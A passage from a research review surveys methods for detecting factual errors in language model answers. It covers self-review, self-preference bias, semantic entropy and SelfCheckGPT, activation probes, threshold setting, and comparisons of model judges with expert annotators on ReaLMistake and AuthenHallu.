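| New session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 48% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 50% |
| New session, text and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 41% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 40% |

Review in a new session did better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), although the reviews in those two conditions were also in different languages. It did not do significantly better than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26), and it found slightly fewer of the factual errors.

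An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage over the single review as well. Song later excluded one of that condition's three runs because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and nobody could confirm that the model had produced them. With that run included, the advantage would have been significant (p = 0.043). The remaining runs also varied a lot, with the new session's F1 at 37.2% in the first run and about 24% in the third.

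This is compatible with the John P. Hale case, where GPT-4's early "yes" probably caused the error and a new session removed it. Song's errors were inserted into finished text, so they didn't follow from an earlier answer by the model. A new session may help more when a model makes a mistake while defending an earlier answer, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Preferring its own answer

A model judging two answers may favour the one it wrote, which researchers call self-preference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model, all now old. The models compared summaries of news articles without being told who had written them, and tended to prefer their own. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise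 their own summaries, the models that recognised them better also preferred them more strongly.

Panickssery and colleagues also swapped the author labels on the summaries. On one set of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary carried their own name, but on the other set the swap made no clear difference. These results don't directly concern factual errors, since one summary can be worse than another without being false.

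Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested models' preference for their own answers on questions with known answers, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Much of this preference was justified. When only one of two answers was right and the strongest models chose their own, they were correct 81% to 89% of the time on the knowledge and coding tests. But when Qwen2.5-72B had answered an MMLU question wrongly and its rival had answered correctly, it still chose its own answer 73% of the time. Models made this mistake less often when they reasoned for longer before choosing.

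Either favouritism or ignorance could produce the 73%. A model that believes Paul Mounsey was born in Ireland will prefer an answer that says so, whoever wrote it. Ignorance could also explain why Chen, Wei and colleagues found the tendency stronger in more accurate models. These models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are more often ones they won't fix by checking again. Li suggests something similar about arithmetic. The most accurate of the three models fixed only 5 of its 30 errors, though 30 errors are too few to show much.

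*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) addresses this objection by controlling for ordinary judging mistakes. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control baseline. Some remained, including on questions about language understanding. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a reference judgement of each answer's quality from the model's own score and still finds self-preference, including in reasoning models. Subtracting quality doesn't remove the effect of a false belief, but rewriting the answers in a uniform style also reduced the preference, which suggests that some of it depends on the wording. So a bias towards the model's own text probably exists, but it is much smaller than the 73% suggests.

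### From arithmetic to facts

Most of the experiments that change the apparent author use planted errors in arithmetic or logic. A planted error is usually one the model wouldn't have made, so the model probably has the knowledge to correct it. Tsui chose planted errors for this reason, and cautions that the 64.5% isn't an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

Tsui also put real errors made by two small models in the user's message. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 5.3% of its 76 errors and Llama 3.1 8B corrected 10.8% of its 130, each with a margin of about five points. They corrected 6.4% and 9.9% of their own mathematical errors on one test set, and both stayed below 13% when the hardest problems were excluded. The same two models had corrected 90% and 65% of the errors planted in grade-school problems when those errors were in the user's message.

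For factual errors, changing the apparent author helped in at most about one case in ten. Missing knowledge is the most likely explanation for most of the rest, though these figures don't prove it. The measure counts only right final answers, and a model might doubt a false birthplace without knowing the true one, so the models may have detected more errors than they corrected. But a model that answers the same question again will sometimes get it right by luck, and Tsui has no condition that measures how often.

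A new session can't supply a fact that the model lacks either, so it helps least with self-consistent errors, the wrong answers that a model repeats each time (see the next section). GPT-4's verdicts on its own answers in the ReaLMistake test set, discussed later, also don't isolate the effect of authorship, because nobody presented the same answers to it as another writer's work.

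## Signals of error from repeated answers and confidence

A model that invents an answer may invent a different one when asked again. Agrawal and colleagues relied on this when they asked a model three times who had written a book and compared the names. Detectors built on the same idea only measure how much the answers disagree, so they don't need the model's assessment of its own answer or a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

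A language model can answer the same question differently each time because it usually chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, favouring more likely tokens. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at 0 the model always chooses the most likely token. Researchers often sample at a temperature of 1 to see what else the model might have written.

### Comparing an answer with other answers

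In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) used GPT-3 to generate encyclopedia passages about 238 subjects, mostly people. Each subject got a main passage, generated at a temperature of 0, and 20 samples, generated at a temperature of 1. The method scores each sentence of the main passage against the samples. The most accurate version prompts ChatGPT with the sentence and one sample at a time, to output yes if the sample supports the sentence and no if it doesn't. A yes counts as 0 and a no as 1, and the sentence's score is the average. For example, if 15 of the 20 samples don't support a sentence about someone's birthplace, that sentence scores 0.75. Another version needs less computation because it replaces ChatGPT with a small classifier that estimates how likely each sample is to contradict the sentence.

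Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. SelfCheckGPT detected these sentences with an area under the precision-recall curve of 93.4 out of 100, compared with 73.0 for random flagging and 87.5 for the best measure based on GPT-3's token probabilities. The task was fairly easy, since 32 of the passages were completely invented. When the researchers set those aside and looked only for entirely false sentences, SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2 and random flagging 29.7. Replacing the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised SelfCheckGPT's score to 65.3 on this harder task but made almost no difference on the easier one.

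Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with a problem that arises when a program compares wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" look different but give the same answer. Their method samples ten answers to a question and has another model, GPT-3.5, judge whether one answer implies another. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The method then computes the entropy over the groups, which measures how widely the answers spread:

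SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c, and the sum is over all groups. The standard version calculates p(c) from the model's token probabilities. When those aren't available, a simpler version uses the share of sampled answers in each group. Farquhar and colleagues found that the simpler version performed about as well.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times where Paul Mounsey was born, and it answers Scotland five times, Ireland three times and England twice. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. Ten different answers would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. If the model answers Ireland all ten times, that answer has a probability of 1 and the entropy is −(1 ln 1), or 0. Ten correct answers of Scotland would also give 0, so the score can't show whether consistent answers are right or wrong.

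The value of 1.03 also describes the question as a whole, so it is the same whether the user received "Scotland" or "Ireland". SelfCheckGPT scores each answer separately. Five of the ten samples fail to support Scotland, which gives it a score of 0.5, and seven fail to support Ireland, which gives it 0.7. SelfCheckGPT, too, gives 0 when all the samples agree.

Answers can also disagree when none of them is wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. The method put the two answers in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain. AmbigQA, a set of deliberately ambiguous questions, includes one about the number of jurors in a criminal trial. Its accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

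Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for showing a model its sampled answers and asking whether the main one was true. The models were from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all now old. Farquhar and colleagues claimed only to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, one model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. They state that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong because it learned from erroneous data.

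### Results on newer models

Both methods have done worse in recent comparisons. *OpenHalDet* tested 16 detectors on the same answers from four open models. The table gives the average AUROC over its eight question-answering sets.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
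| Confidence the model states | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.644 |
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Asking whether its answer is true | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |

Token probabilities from a single answer did better than either sampling method on all four models and required much less computation. The comparison slightly disadvantages semantic entropy, because it used five samples per question, while Farquhar and colleagues used ten. Several of the question sets supply a text to read, so the averages mix factual errors with errors of faithfulness to the text.

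Semantic entropy scored even lower on a much newer model. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, sampled answers from GPT-5.4 on seven test sets and found AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62 for semantic entropy. The main reason was that the sampled answers often fell into a single group even when they were wrong, which makes semantic entropy 0. This happened for 39% of the hallucinated answers on AmbigQA and 99% of those on a set of invented financial summaries.

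However, some of those answers probably did differ, and the grouping step discarded the differences. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, were similar enough. Two sentences that differ in one digit can have nearly identical embeddings. In one of their examples, the right answer is 15 December 2022 and the model answers 15 December 2021. A variant that keeps the degree of similarity instead of sorting answers into groups scored 0.750 on the financial summaries, compared with 0.492 for ordinary semantic entropy, and 0.774 on handwritten cheques, compared with 0.500.

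On finance and law questions that GPT-5.4 had to answer from memory, this variant didn't help much (AUROC 0.538). The best signal was how much the average token probability varied between sampled answers (0.721). So even when a model repeats an answer, its token probabilities can give some sign of error. The test sets had between 30 and 200 questions, and on every one the best method's confidence interval overlapped at least one other method's, so the ranking of methods is uncertain.

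*BEACON* (2026) reports similar figures, 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for an approximation of SelfCheckGPT, but it promotes a rival detector that combines 31 measurements. None of these tests repeats the 2024 experiment with only the models changed, so the newer models may not account for the whole fall from 0.79 to around 0.6. Still, 0.79 is a poor guide to how well semantic entropy will work on a new model and a new set of questions.

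### Errors that a model repeats

Better grouping of answers cannot reveal an error when all the answers are the same. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave identical outputs in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. The paper proposes retraining models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain. This could expose errors the model is uncertain about, but it is less likely to expose those it has learned as facts.

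Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these cases in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's answer at a temperature of 0 and 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error. They called all other wrong answers inconsistent errors. Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends on these settings, since another sample or a higher temperature might have produced a different answer.

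Tan and colleagues tested nine Llama and Qwen models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. They counted self-consistent errors, which a model repeats when asked the same question again, separately from inconsistent errors, which vary between attempts. Inconsistent errors fell steeply as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as numerous or rose slightly, and so made up a growing share of all errors. This may be partly because larger models' answers vary less in general, which would make any remaining error more likely to recur. Tan and colleagues didn't establish the cause, and all nine models date from 2024.

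They then tested four kinds of detector on four models: token probabilities, asking the model whether its answer was true, semantic entropy, and a probe. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations and graded answers (a later section covers probes). They built separate test sets for the two kinds of error, with the same number of errors in each. The AUROCs below are averages of the published figures over the four models and two question sets.

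| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

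Semantic entropy was almost bound to fail on the self-consistent errors, because the researchers had selected them for having answers that agreed. Their entropy is therefore close to 0, while some correct answers vary and have higher entropy. The results for the other detectors are more informative, because the definition doesn't force token probabilities or a direct question to fail. Their lower performance suggests that a repeated error looks much like a known fact by several measures. The probes also performed worse, but they still ranked most self-consistent errors as more likely to be wrong than correct answers, so the model's activations held some information that wasn't apparent from its answers.

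Tan and colleagues' remedy uses a second model, because different models seldom repeat the same mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. They gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model and trained another probe on its activations. The final score is (1 − λ) × the first probe's score + λ × the second probe's score, with λ chosen on separate graded answers. Because the second model doesn't have to write anything, this takes less compute than sampling answers from it.

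The gain may come largely from the second model's greater knowledge. The second model was larger than the first in every pairing used for the table. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors in science, the first probe alone scored 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874, and adding the first probe raised this only to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best λ was 1, which ignores the first model's activations. But combining the first probe with one on a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, still raised the score to 0.845, so size can't be the whole explanation. Tan and colleagues didn't compare the method with asking the larger model the question and checking whether its answer matched.

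A second model has a different memory, whereas the experiments in the last section changed an answer's apparent author but left the judge's memory the same. Using a second model still requires labels, though, because both probes learn from graded answers.

### Confidence inside the model

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for a sign of doubt that forms in a model before anyone asks it to judge its answer. They mainly studied Google's Gemma 3 27B, an open model from 2025. It answered 7,227 trivia questions from memory and stated its confidence on a ten-step scale. In a new prompt, the researchers showed the model the question and its answer and told it to reply Y or N depending on whether the answer was correct. They then asked for a second answer.

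Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it caught 32% of its errors (recall) and rejected 2% of its correct answers (false alarm rate). Since 75.5% of its answers were correct, about 84% of those it rejected were wrong (precision). Gemma made these errors while trying to answer correctly, unlike the sentences in Kadotani and colleagues' test. Its recall was within the range for the models in that test when they, like Gemma, had to answer at once.

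The researchers measured Gemma's activations at the line break just after its answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so these activations can reflect the question and the answer but not the request for a verdict that follows. They then trained a probe on the activations to predict whether Gemma's verdict would be Y or N. The training needed no external labels because the targets were Gemma's own verdicts.

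Gemma's activations before it is asked to check its answer predict almost perfectly whether it will flag an error. The probe of these activations had an AUROC of 0.986, while the best prediction from Gemma's stated confidence, its token probabilities and the correctness of its answer reached 0.908. Among wrong answers alone, the probe scored 0.958 and the other measures 0.715.

The 0.986 measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict on its own answers, not how well it finds errors, and Gemma labels most of its errors correct. Stated confidence predicted whether the answer was actually right with an AUROC of 0.74, and token probabilities did so with 0.76. If anything, the probe's success is discouraging for detecting the errors Gemma missed, because their activations resembled those of other answers it accepted. A probe trained on correctness might still find a signal of error in those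 activations.

Further experiments suggest that this signal helps produce the verdict. When the researchers replaced the input for the answer's tokens with averages, Gemma became almost unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring only the activations at the line break in one middle layer recovered about 74% of the lost ability. But disrupting the line break alone did not make Gemma's judgments worse, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much the same information.

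The evidence on correction is weaker. Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of those it had accepted, but only about a third of the changes produced a right answer. Stated confidence and the strength of the verdict did not help predict which changes would succeed, while a probe on the activations reached an AUROC of 0.614 on the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed.

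Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations encode whether it has the knowledge to fix an error. The score of 0.614 gives this only modest support, especially since a control that used only the words and the word count scored 0.585 at predicting whether the second answer was correct. Scores were higher for the smaller Qwen2.5 7B (0.774) and when Gemma judged false answers written by GPT-4o (0.81 to 0.86). When a model tries to correct its own factual errors, these signals predict detection (the model's own verdict on its answer) much more reliably than correction.

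### Turning a score into a flag

Most of these methods produce a score, so someone has to choose a threshold above which to flag an answer. With ten samples, a semantic entropy threshold of 0.4 would flag the 5–3–2 split in the Mounsey example and pass a 9–1 split, which scores 0.33. Neither the scores alone nor AUROC can show whether 0.4 is a sensible choice.

Limiting false alarms to 5% requires a set of answers known to be right, so that the threshold can be set at the score only 5% of them exceed. Setting it precisely takes many labels. With 200 right answers, ten would lie above the threshold, and the true false alarm rate could plausibly be from 3% to 9%. With a 1% limit, only two of the 200 would lie above it.

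Setting a limit on the error rate among answers that pass a detector also requires known wrong answers and the base rate of errors. Suppose a threshold flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, 80 wrong answers and 720 right ones pass, so 10% of the passed answers are wrong. If 400 are wrong, 160 wrong answers and 540 right ones pass, and the error rate rises to 23%. The labelled answers therefore need to resemble the answers the detector will check.

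Pawar and colleagues compared detectors at false alarm rates from 1% to 15% and found that the best method depended on both the rate allowed and the test set. Allowing more false alarms caught many more errors on some sets but hardly any more on the financial summaries. Semantic entropy is 0 when all of a model's answers to a question fall into one group, as they did for 99% of hallucinations. Any threshold above 0 misses those errors, so recall can't exceed 1%. Catching them would require flagging every question with consistent answers, including those the model answered correctly.

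Sampling temperature can also affect how well a detector identifies errors. One family of detectors that Pawar and colleagues trained on labelled answers had an average AUROC of 0.70 on AmbigQA at a temperature of 0.5, but 0.46 at 1.2. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, the same detectors did better at the higher temperature. A threshold chosen for one model and temperature should therefore be rechecked when either changes.

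Someone who can check only 50 answers a day can skip choosing a threshold and check the 50 that the detector scores highest. This requires no labels, but it gives no estimate of how many errors remain among the other answers. To estimate that, they would have to check a random sample of those answers.

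## Model judges against expert annotators on the same answers

Checking a sample of answers by hand helps only if people catch errors that a detector misses. Kamoi and colleagues tested this in 2024 and reported that "all LLM-based error detectors perform much worse than humans". Their abstract states this without conditions, but the finding is based on twelve models from early 2024 and 210 answers judged by experts, and only one of the study's three tasks tested factual knowledge.

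### The ReaLMistake answers

The test set, ReaLMistake, contains 420 answers from GPT-4 and 480 from Llama 2 70B. The researchers wanted mistakes that models make while trying to answer properly, and that people can agree on. Models no longer made enough mistakes on grade-school mathematics, and specialist questions would have been too hard for the annotators. The researchers chose three tasks that need only school mathematics and facts from Wikipedia, but on which models still make mistakes.

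In the first task, the model writes a mathematics problem and its solution, following a list of requirements. One list included relative speed on a circular track and rounding to the nearest whole number. GPT-4 wrote a problem about a single runner who covers exactly 32 kilometres, so it involved no relative speed and needed no rounding.

The second task is to check whether web text supports every part of a sentence from Wikipedia. Kamoi and colleagues call this fact verification, but it tests faithfulness to the text. One sentence said that the rugby player Mick Adams was born in Widnes. The text mentioned only that he had captained the Widnes team, and GPT-4 wrongly treated that as confirmation.

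Only the third task, answerability classification, tests factual knowledge. The model has to answer a question from memory, or call it unanswerable if it contains a mistake or requires knowledge from after a given date. For two thirds of the questions, the researchers had GPT-4 add a correct detail and then make it false. For the rest, they chose a date meant to make the question unanswerable. One question was about the era of the Norwegian composer after whom the Grieg crater on Mars is named. GPT-4 answered correctly that Edvard Grieg composed in the Romantic era, but it should have called the question unanswerable because the crater is on Mercury.

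Fourteen faculty members and graduate students labelled the answers. One annotator marked each answer and another verified it. This took about six minutes per case and 90 hours in total. They sorted the errors into four overlapping categories: faulty reasoning, ignored instructions, unfaithfulness to a supplied text, and false factual knowledge. About 62% of GPT-4's answers and 81% of Llama 2's contained at least one error.

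### What the experts and the models caught

Each model judge was given the original task and the answer, and had to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. It had no worked examples or search engine. Human experts judged 35 answers from each of the six sets (three tasks, each with answers from two models) and had an average F1 of 95.7. The table gives recall and then precision on GPT-4's answers.

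| Judge | Problem writing | Checking against a text | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0613 (judging its own answers) | 48.0% / 94.4% | 6.8% / 100% | 11.5% / 79.9% |
| GPT-4-0125 | 59.5% / 88.9% | 11.9% / 95.0% | 12.6% / 88.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35.9% / 94.9% | 38.6% / 78.2% | 26.4% / 74.9% |
| Experts | 81.8% / 100% | 95.5% / 95.5% | 86.4% / 95.0% |

GPT-4-0125 was usually right when it flagged an answer, but it missed most of the errors. On answerability, it caught about 11 of 87 errors.

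F1 hides this pattern. A detector that flagged every one of GPT-4's answers would have about 62% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of about 77. None of the twelve models scored that high on any of the three tasks. The best scores were 70.9, 69.9 and 69.8, and only the first came from a GPT-4 model. The other two came from Llama 2 models that flagged most answers, right or wrong. GPT-4-0125 had an F1 of only 22.1 on answerability because it missed so many errors, but its flags were right 88% of the time, compared with 62% for flags placed at random.

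Kamoi and colleagues also found that models rated higher by users tended to have higher precision and lower recall. On the answerability task, the rank correlation between a model's user rating and its recall on GPT-4's answers was −0.75. The weaker models achieved their recall largely by labeling every answer as incorrect, so this correlation doesn't show that better models are worse at spotting errors.

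On answerability, GPT-4-0125 caught 62.1% of Llama 2's errors but 12.6% of GPT-4's. The two versions of GPT-4 may share blind spots, because they probably learned many of the same things. But Llama 2's mistakes were also more often visible in the response itself. Annotators found faulty reasoning in 48% of its answerability responses and in 22% of GPT-4's. For example, Llama 2 did call the Grieg question unanswerable, but only because Grieg was no longer alive to compose when the crater got its name. Neither explanation covers all the results, since Claude 3 Opus caught a smaller share of Llama 2's errors (13.3%) than of GPT-4's.

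### Other prompts and repeated verdicts

The wording of the prompt strongly affected some judges. Telling a model to detect errors, instead of asking whether the response was valid, raised recall by an average of 17 percentage points across all models and tasks. Changing the order of the two possible verdicts shifted recall by 16 points with one wording and 27 with the other, though Kamoi and colleagues contradict themselves about which order gave the higher recall. The effects varied widely between models. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus changed much less than most, so a better choice among these prompts would not have made the strongest judges much better. Adding a checklist of steps had no consistent effect. On answerability, it raised GPT-4-0125's F1 by 6 points and lowered Claude 3 Opus's by 8.5.

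The researchers also tried self-consistency, which here means asking a judge for a verdict five times and taking the majority. They tested it on 50 of GPT-4's answers to each task. On problem writing, GPT-4-0125 caught three more errors, raising its recall from 65.5% to 75.9%. This was the only gain with even weak statistical support (p < 0.1). On answerability, it caught 3 of 28 errors, down from 4.

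Majority voting can smooth out verdicts that vary, but it is a poor remedy for low recall because it can't recover errors that a judge misses on most attempts. If a judge had an independent 14% chance of flagging an error each time, it would flag that error in at least three of five attempts only about 2% of the time. GPT-4-0125 still caught 3 of 28 errors by majority vote, more than this rate would predict, which suggests that it tended to flag the same few errors each time and pass the rest.

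Voting across different models did no better. The researchers ran three open models with all four prompts and took the majority of the twelve verdicts. On GPT-4's answerability responses, the majority vote caught 17.2% of the errors. Llama 2 70B alone caught 79.3%, though with many false alarms, and the other two models caught 29.6% and 8.9%.

### The factual task

Answerability is the part of ReaLMistake closest to the subject of this report. The next table adds two approximate columns. The first is the share of right answers that each judge flagged as wrong, calculated from the published recall and accuracy. The second is balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%.

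| Judge | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0613 | 11.5% | 5% | 20.0 | 53% |
| GPT-4-0125 | 12.6% | 3% | 22.1 | 55% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 26.4% | 15% | 38.5 | 56% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 31.6% | 16% | 40.7 | 58% |
| Llama 2 13B | 81.3% | 83% | 69.8 | 49% |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 76.6 | 50% |
| Experts | 86.4% | 8% | 90.5 | 89% |

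The models' F1 scores range from 20 to 70, but their balanced accuracies are all within 8 points of guessing. Llama 2 13B had one of the two highest F1 scores on this task, but it flagged right answers about as often as wrong ones. Claude 3 Opus caught twice as many errors as GPT-4-0125, mostly because it flagged more answers overall. A lower threshold for flagging answers would not have closed the gap with the experts, because the models barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

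A recall of 12% is also far below the 58% that GPT-4 Turbo reached in Kadotani and colleagues' test, where it judged short sentences that it had falsified on request. This fits the expectation that models catch fewer of their real errors than of the errors they make on request, but the tests differ in other ways. An answerability judge has to read a question and an answer, notice that the question contains a claim, and doubt that claim. An answer can count as wrong even if every sentence that addresses the question is true.

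Missing knowledge may not explain all the failures. GPT-4 had supplied many of the details before altering them, so it probably knew at least some of the facts it later failed to check. But its original details may also have been wrong, and nobody tested whether the judges knew the relevant facts.

Not all of the errors were factual. Annotators marked false factual knowledge in 57 of GPT-4's 87 wrong answers, and some of those may have had other faults. Kamoi and colleagues report recall only for the whole task, so the share of purely factual errors that each model caught is unknown.

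Models also reached some correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. GPT-4-0125, Claude 3 Opus and Qwen 1.5 72B found no error in the Grieg answer and repeated its claim that the crater is on Mars. Mixtral and Llama 2 70B flagged the answer, which counts as a success. But Mixtral's reason was that the answer didn't mention the assumed date, and Llama 2's was that the question asked about a future event in the past tense. The researchers reviewed samples of the models' explanations by hand and found that open models often gave wrong reasons for right verdicts. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a set of long solutions with flaws marked by experts, deals with this by scoring the verdict and the identification of the flaw separately.

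### What the experts had that the models lacked

The instructions for labelling answerability told annotators to verify every claim in a question against Wikipedia or another trustworthy source, while the models had to rely on memory. Kamoi and colleagues don't specify whether the experts in the 35-answer test could look things up too. Doing so would help with facts such as which planet has a Grieg crater, which few people know from memory but anyone could find quickly. If the experts could look things up, their 86.4% recall measures how well people find errors with that help, and the comparison with the models is unfair by the standard that Kamoi and other co-authors set out in their survey of self-correction.

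The result is still useful to someone choosing between a person with a browser and a 2024 model without one, but it doesn't show that people are better at judging facts from what they already know.

The annotators' instructions also mentioned that many of the questions were unanswerable and that the researchers had introduced mistakes on purpose. The annotators had nine pages of guidance and at least five practice cases for each task, with feedback, and those who made major mistakes got more cases until they understood the rules. The models received a short prompt that defined an error as a failure to follow any instruction or requirement in the task. People look harder for mistakes when they have been warned about them, but no model received that warning, so its effect on the models' recall is unknown.

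The human score is also limited because it measures agreement with labels made by similar people. Kamoi and colleagues present it as a check on human agreement. If annotators with the same training misunderstood the rules in the same way, the score would count their shared mistake as correct. The researchers also dropped 3.8% of the cases because of unrelated faults, such as bad grammar, or because it was unclear whether the answer was wrong. Dropping unclear cases raises agreement between people.

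The small sample matters less than these differences. The published percentages are consistent with the experts catching 19 of 22 errors in GPT-4's answerability responses, with one false alarm. With so few errors, the experts' true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 95%, but even 67% is far above the recall of any model that could tell wrong answers from correct ones.

The comparison is fairest when the task is to check a sentence against a text, because the judge needs only the text. On this task, the experts caught 95.5% of the errors in GPT-4's answers, with a balanced accuracy of about 94%, compared with about 59% for Claude 3 Opus, the best of the twelve models. Training and expectations may have helped the experts here too. In the Mick Adams case, both GPT-4-0125 and Claude 3 Opus accepted the claim that the text confirmed his birthplace, though they flagged the answer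 for other reasons. ReaLMistake therefore gives good evidence that experts beat the models of early 2024 at finding faithfulness errors, but much weaker evidence about factual errors.

### Later models

No one seems to have published a rerun of ReaLMistake with models from 2025 or 2026, and none of the twelve original judges was a reasoning model of the kind now common.

Tests of slightly newer models found some of the same weaknesses. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had trouble judging answers to which the researchers had added false information, especially when the change was subtle. Comparing two nearly identical answers seemed to help, but accuracy was still only 66.7% and 68.5%, and both models sometimes invented reasons for preferring one answer. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), which tested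 for errors of reasoning, reports that two early reasoning models, o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, tended to assume solutions were correct without evaluating them thoroughly.

Models from 2026 would probably do better, since GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro distinguished true facts from altered ones well above chance in Davidson and colleagues' closed-book test. But that test asked directly whether single statements were true, and a false detail inside a question about something else may be harder to notice. Someone would need to repeat the comparison with current models before we could conclude that their recall is about 12% or that they are much worse than people.

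### Errors from real conversations

The errors in ReaLMistake arose naturally, but on tasks designed to cause them. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) instead used conversations people had with 25 models between April and August 2023. Its test set, AuthenHallu, contains 400 English conversations, each with two questions and two answers.

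Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%). Ren and colleagues define a hallucination broadly, as output that is incorrect or inconsistent with the context or the user's input. In 157 cases the answer conflicted with facts. For example, one model claimed that an object falling from 100 metres lands with a different amount of energy than it gained when lifted to that height. In 85 other cases the answer conflicted with the user's request. When one user asked how to make amphetamines, the model described the drug instead, which counted as a hallucination even though the description could be accurate.

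Three annotators with computing degrees independently labelled the first 200 conversations. Their agreement was 0.591 on Fleiss's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. The average F1 between pairs of annotators was 73.8, so even trained people often disagreed about these open-ended answers. The lead annotator settled the disagreements, and one annotator labelled the remaining 200 conversations alone.

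Six open models then judged the answers.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 63.3% | 64.5% | 63.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.9% | 72.1% | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.9% | 49.8% | 51.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.4% | 49.0% | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 45.8% | 50.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.0% | 27.9% | 38.5 |

Errors are less common here than in ReaLMistake, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 48. Five of the six models scored higher. Qwen3 32B caught 162 of the 251 errors and wrongly flagged about 17% of the correct answers, for a balanced accuracy of about 74%. Seeing the first exchange before judging the second raised its F1 slightly, to 64.3, but lowered the F1 of the other five. As in ReaLMistake, combining several models by majority vote didn't beat the best single model.

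The best model's F1 is only ten points below the F1 of 73.8 between annotators. On GPT-4's answers in ReaLMistake, GPT-4-0125 was 54 points below the experts on average. The ten-point gap doesn't directly compare skill, because the annotators' F1 measures how well they matched one another on half of the conversations, while the models had to match the final labels on all of them. An annotator scored against the final labels would probably do better than 73.8, because the annotators' own verdicts helped determine those labels. But some labels are probably wrong, particularly those made by only one person, and a model loses points for disagreeing with a wrong label.

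AuthenHallu's conditions were also easier for the models in some respects. The model judges were newer than the chatbots whose answers they evaluated, so they may have known facts that the chatbots got wrong. Nobody had planted false details in the questions to mislead them. The scores combine factual errors with failures to address the request, which a judge can often spot without knowing the relevant facts. Ren and colleagues describe the annotators' training but not whether they could look things up, so here too the annotators may have had sources that the models lacked. The comparison includes none of the large commercial models.

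### A contest with verified answers

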